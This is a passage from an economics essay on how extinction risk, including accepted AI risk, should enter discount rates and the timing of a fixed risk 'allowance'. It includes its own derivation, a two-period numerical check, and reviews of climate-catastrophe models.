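Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to the paradox. If people believe that an intervention would lower the extinction risk, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. But anyone who proposes an intervention against extinction would believe that it lowers the risk, so the exception covers nearly every case the paradox was meant to explain. The paradox still gives a reason to invest less in things like flood barriers, which are useful only if people survive to need them.

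Learning of a 0.1% extinction hazard would also have a barely noticeable effect on discount rates. Growiec and Prettner cite an analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, and they put the rate in most large economic models at around 5%. People more likely neglect extinction risk because they dismiss dangers that have never yet materialised, a tendency Growiec and Prettner also mention.

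#### Whether the background hazard will fall

David Thorstad makes a related argument. Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe both that the risk is high and that preventing catastrophe is enormously valuable. If the risk stays high, the first belief weakens the case for the second. Suppose each century carries the same chance of extinction. Removing all of this century's risk then adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whether the chance is 1% or 50%, because a higher chance means more risk to remove now but a shorter expected future after that.

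The argument isn't circular, because today's planner can't control the later risks. If those risks are high, V is small, so the planner has less to lose by risking it.

It does depend on the hazard staying high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss the possibility that humanity is instead passing through a "time of perils", when the risk is high but temporary. They trace the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan and name Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord among those who stress its implications. Thorstad objects that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their own model as a defence, in which growing wealth makes people willing to pay for more safety.

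There are more concrete reasons to expect the risk to fall. Cheap sensors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases from spreading. Governments might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction using AI systems that all of them have inspected. Settlements in space would make one disaster unlikely to reach everybody. But old threats such as nuclear weapons tend to remain as new ones appear, and dangerous tools become cheaper and easier to get. A level of risk per laboratory that is tolerable with ten high-security laboratories may not be with a hundred. The protective technologies are also partly products of AI, so how safe the future becomes may depend on the decisions that the allowance governs.

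How much the disagreement matters depends on pure time preference. In the table, the background hazard is 1% a year and either stays there or falls to 0.001% after a century. The last two rows apply the simple depletion formula with ε = 1.

| | Hazard stays at 1% | Hazard falls after a century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future in years, ρ = 0 | 100 | about 36,900 |
| Value of the future in years, ρ = 0.5% | 67 | 96 |
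| Allowance used in the first century, ρ = 0 | 63% | 0.2% |
| Allowance used in the first century, ρ = 0.5% | 78% | 54% |

With no time preference, the whole plan depends on whether the extinction risk will fall. Even someone who gave that a one-in-ten chance would value the future at about 3,800 years, 38 times its value if the risk were certain not to fall, because the long future that would follow makes up most of the average. With the median economist's ρ of 0.5%, the same one-in-ten chance raises the value of the future by only 4%.

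A falling hazard acts like a falling discount rate. It favours using some of the allowance soon, while the chance that nobody will be around to use it later is still high, and spreading the rest over a very long time.

### Making survival part of the problem

The planner can avoid the circularity by leaving AI risk out of the discount rate and treating survival as a result of the plan. No published model seems to do this for a fixed allowance, so the derivation below is new, though it uses only standard methods.

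Let b(h) now stand for all of a year's welfare when the accepted AI hazard is h, including what people would have without taking any risk. V and μ are still the continuation value and the shadow price of the allowance, both measured in the welfare of the current year. Each year, people enjoy b(h), and in return three things reduce the value of what is to come. Time preference and the background hazard take (ρ + λ)V. The AI hazard takes h · V. Using up the allowance takes h · μ. On the best plan, the two sides balance:

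b(h) = (ρ + λ)V + hV + hμ.

The planner chooses h to make b(h) − hV − hμ as large as possible, which gives

b′(h) = V + μ.

An extra unit of risk must bring enough benefit to make up for the future it endangers and for the allowance it uses.

To find the timing, follow V and μ from one year to the next, supposing that the future is endless and that the background hazard and the menu of benefits never change. A unit of allowance saved for later is worth having only if people survive to use it, and its benefits come later. Its value to survivors therefore has to rise by the full rate ρ + λ + h, including the AI hazard. Meanwhile V falls by hμ a year, because survivors have less allowance left. The benefit needed to justify a risk changes by the sum of the two:

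(ρ + λ + h)μ − hμ = (ρ + λ)μ.

The AI hazard has two equal and opposite effects on when to use the allowance, so it cancels out. It makes saved allowance less likely to be of use, which favours using it now, but using it now leaves a poorer future. Only time preference and the background hazard still favour taking risk earlier.

As in the simpler formula that counts V, they apply only to μ. Substituting the balance equation shows what this means. Each year, the required benefit rises by

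(ρ + λ) · b′(h) − [b(h) − h · b′(h)].

The first term reflects the usual reason to get benefits early. The second is roughly a year's ordinary welfare, and it favors waiting, because if a unit of risk is going to kill everyone, taking it a year later lets them live that year first.

In the example used earlier for counting V, doubling a year's hazard adds benefits worth 0.7% of a year's welfare. With ρ at 1%, λ at 0.1% and a 1% allowance, V is about 91 years and μ starts at about 53. The required benefit therefore rises by 0.4% a year at first, compared with 1.1% in the model that leaves out survival. As the allowance runs down, μ grows and the yearly rise approaches 1.1%.

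#### A check with two periods

A two-period case makes the result easy to verify. In each period, welfare is 1 + 2√h, so people have 1 unit without any risk and gain more by accepting some, with diminishing returns (ε is ½). The total allowance is 0.02. A catastrophe strikes at the end of a period, after people have enjoyed that period's welfare. Nothing follows the second period, so only a catastrophe in the first destroys any welfare.

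If β is the weight on the second period, the planner chooses the first hazard, h₁, to maximise

1 + 2√h₁ + β · e^(−h₁) · (1 + 2√(0.02 − h₁)).

The factor e^(−h₁) is the chance of reaching the second period. The table gives the share of the allowance used in the first period, for three discount rates per period and three ways of treating the AI hazard:

| Treatment of the AI hazard | Rate 0 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 |
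|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 50.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| Add it to the discount rate as if it were fixed | 50.5% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| Make survival part of the problem | 44.5% | 49.8% | 70.2% |

Adding the AI hazard to the discount rate shifts risk toward the first period, which is the wrong direction, though the shift is small because the allowance is small. The correct treatment shifts risk toward the second period, and by more, because a catastrophe in the first period eliminates the second. At a discount rate of 0.1, this reason to wait almost exactly offsets the discounting, and the society splits its allowance almost evenly between the periods. At 0.5, the second period counts for less, so losing it matters less and the correction shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.9.

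The cancellation in the endless version would not be exact if conditions changed. Better safety research or a falling background hazard would add terms, as they do in the simpler model, but neither would put the accepted AI hazard back into the discount rate.

### Published models with a hazard that people control

Climate economists met the same problem earlier. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, study an economy in which greenhouse gases can trigger a sudden catastrophe. The yearly hazard, h(Q), rises with the amount of gas in the atmosphere, Q, and the discount rate for goods becomes

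ρ + h(Q) + ηg.

Adding an extinction hazard raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for early cuts in emissions. But emissions determine the hazard, so cutting them also lowers the rate, which strengthens the case.

Tsur and Zemel find that households in an unregulated market take the hazard into account when they decide how much to save, but not when they decide how much to emit, because no household's own emissions change the hazard noticeably. In the long run, the economy emits at the highest rate that is profitable, and the hazard settles at its maximum. Because people discount heavily for this danger, which they jointly create, they leave less capital to later generations.

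A planner who counts both effects ends emissions within a finite time, and the hazard from them then fades to zero. A government can get the same result from a market by taxing each tonne of emissions at the value of the damage it does by raising the hazard. In the growing economy, this tax eventually rises at ηg a year, because a richer society has more to lose while the savings from dirty fuel stay limited. Without growth, the best tax reduces emissions but does not end them.

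Tsur and Zemel attribute the result of complete elimination partly to their simplifying assumptions, such as a constant price for clean energy. The catastrophe in their model is also milder than extinction, since consumption drops to a fixed level and then grows again. The contrast between the market and the planner doesn't seem to depend on these details. AI companies that each treat the total risk as given are in the same position as the households in the model.

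Hashem and Marrouch (2023), in *Polluting resource extraction and climate risk*, come closer to the allowance problem by treating the atmosphere as a resource that emissions use up. They find that the atmosphere's shadow price should rise faster when the climate might change suddenly, and faster still if the probability of that change is fixed than if emissions affect it. In the allowance problem, a planner who wrongly treats the AI hazard as fixed likewise makes the required benefit rise too fast, and so takes too much risk early.

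In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of technology and extinction risk, ρ contains time preference and unavoidable natural risks, while the risk from technology affects the chance of survival, which the planner controls. They take today's 0.1% hazard from Stern, who put it in the discount rate, but their planner can reduce it. An analyst who combined Stern's ρ with their hazard would count that 0.1% twice.

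Their planner has no limit on total risk, so μ is zero and the condition for the best plan is b′(h) = V. The term (ρ + λ)μ is also zero, which is why a higher ρ makes their planner accept more risk but doesn't make the hazard fall faster in the long run.
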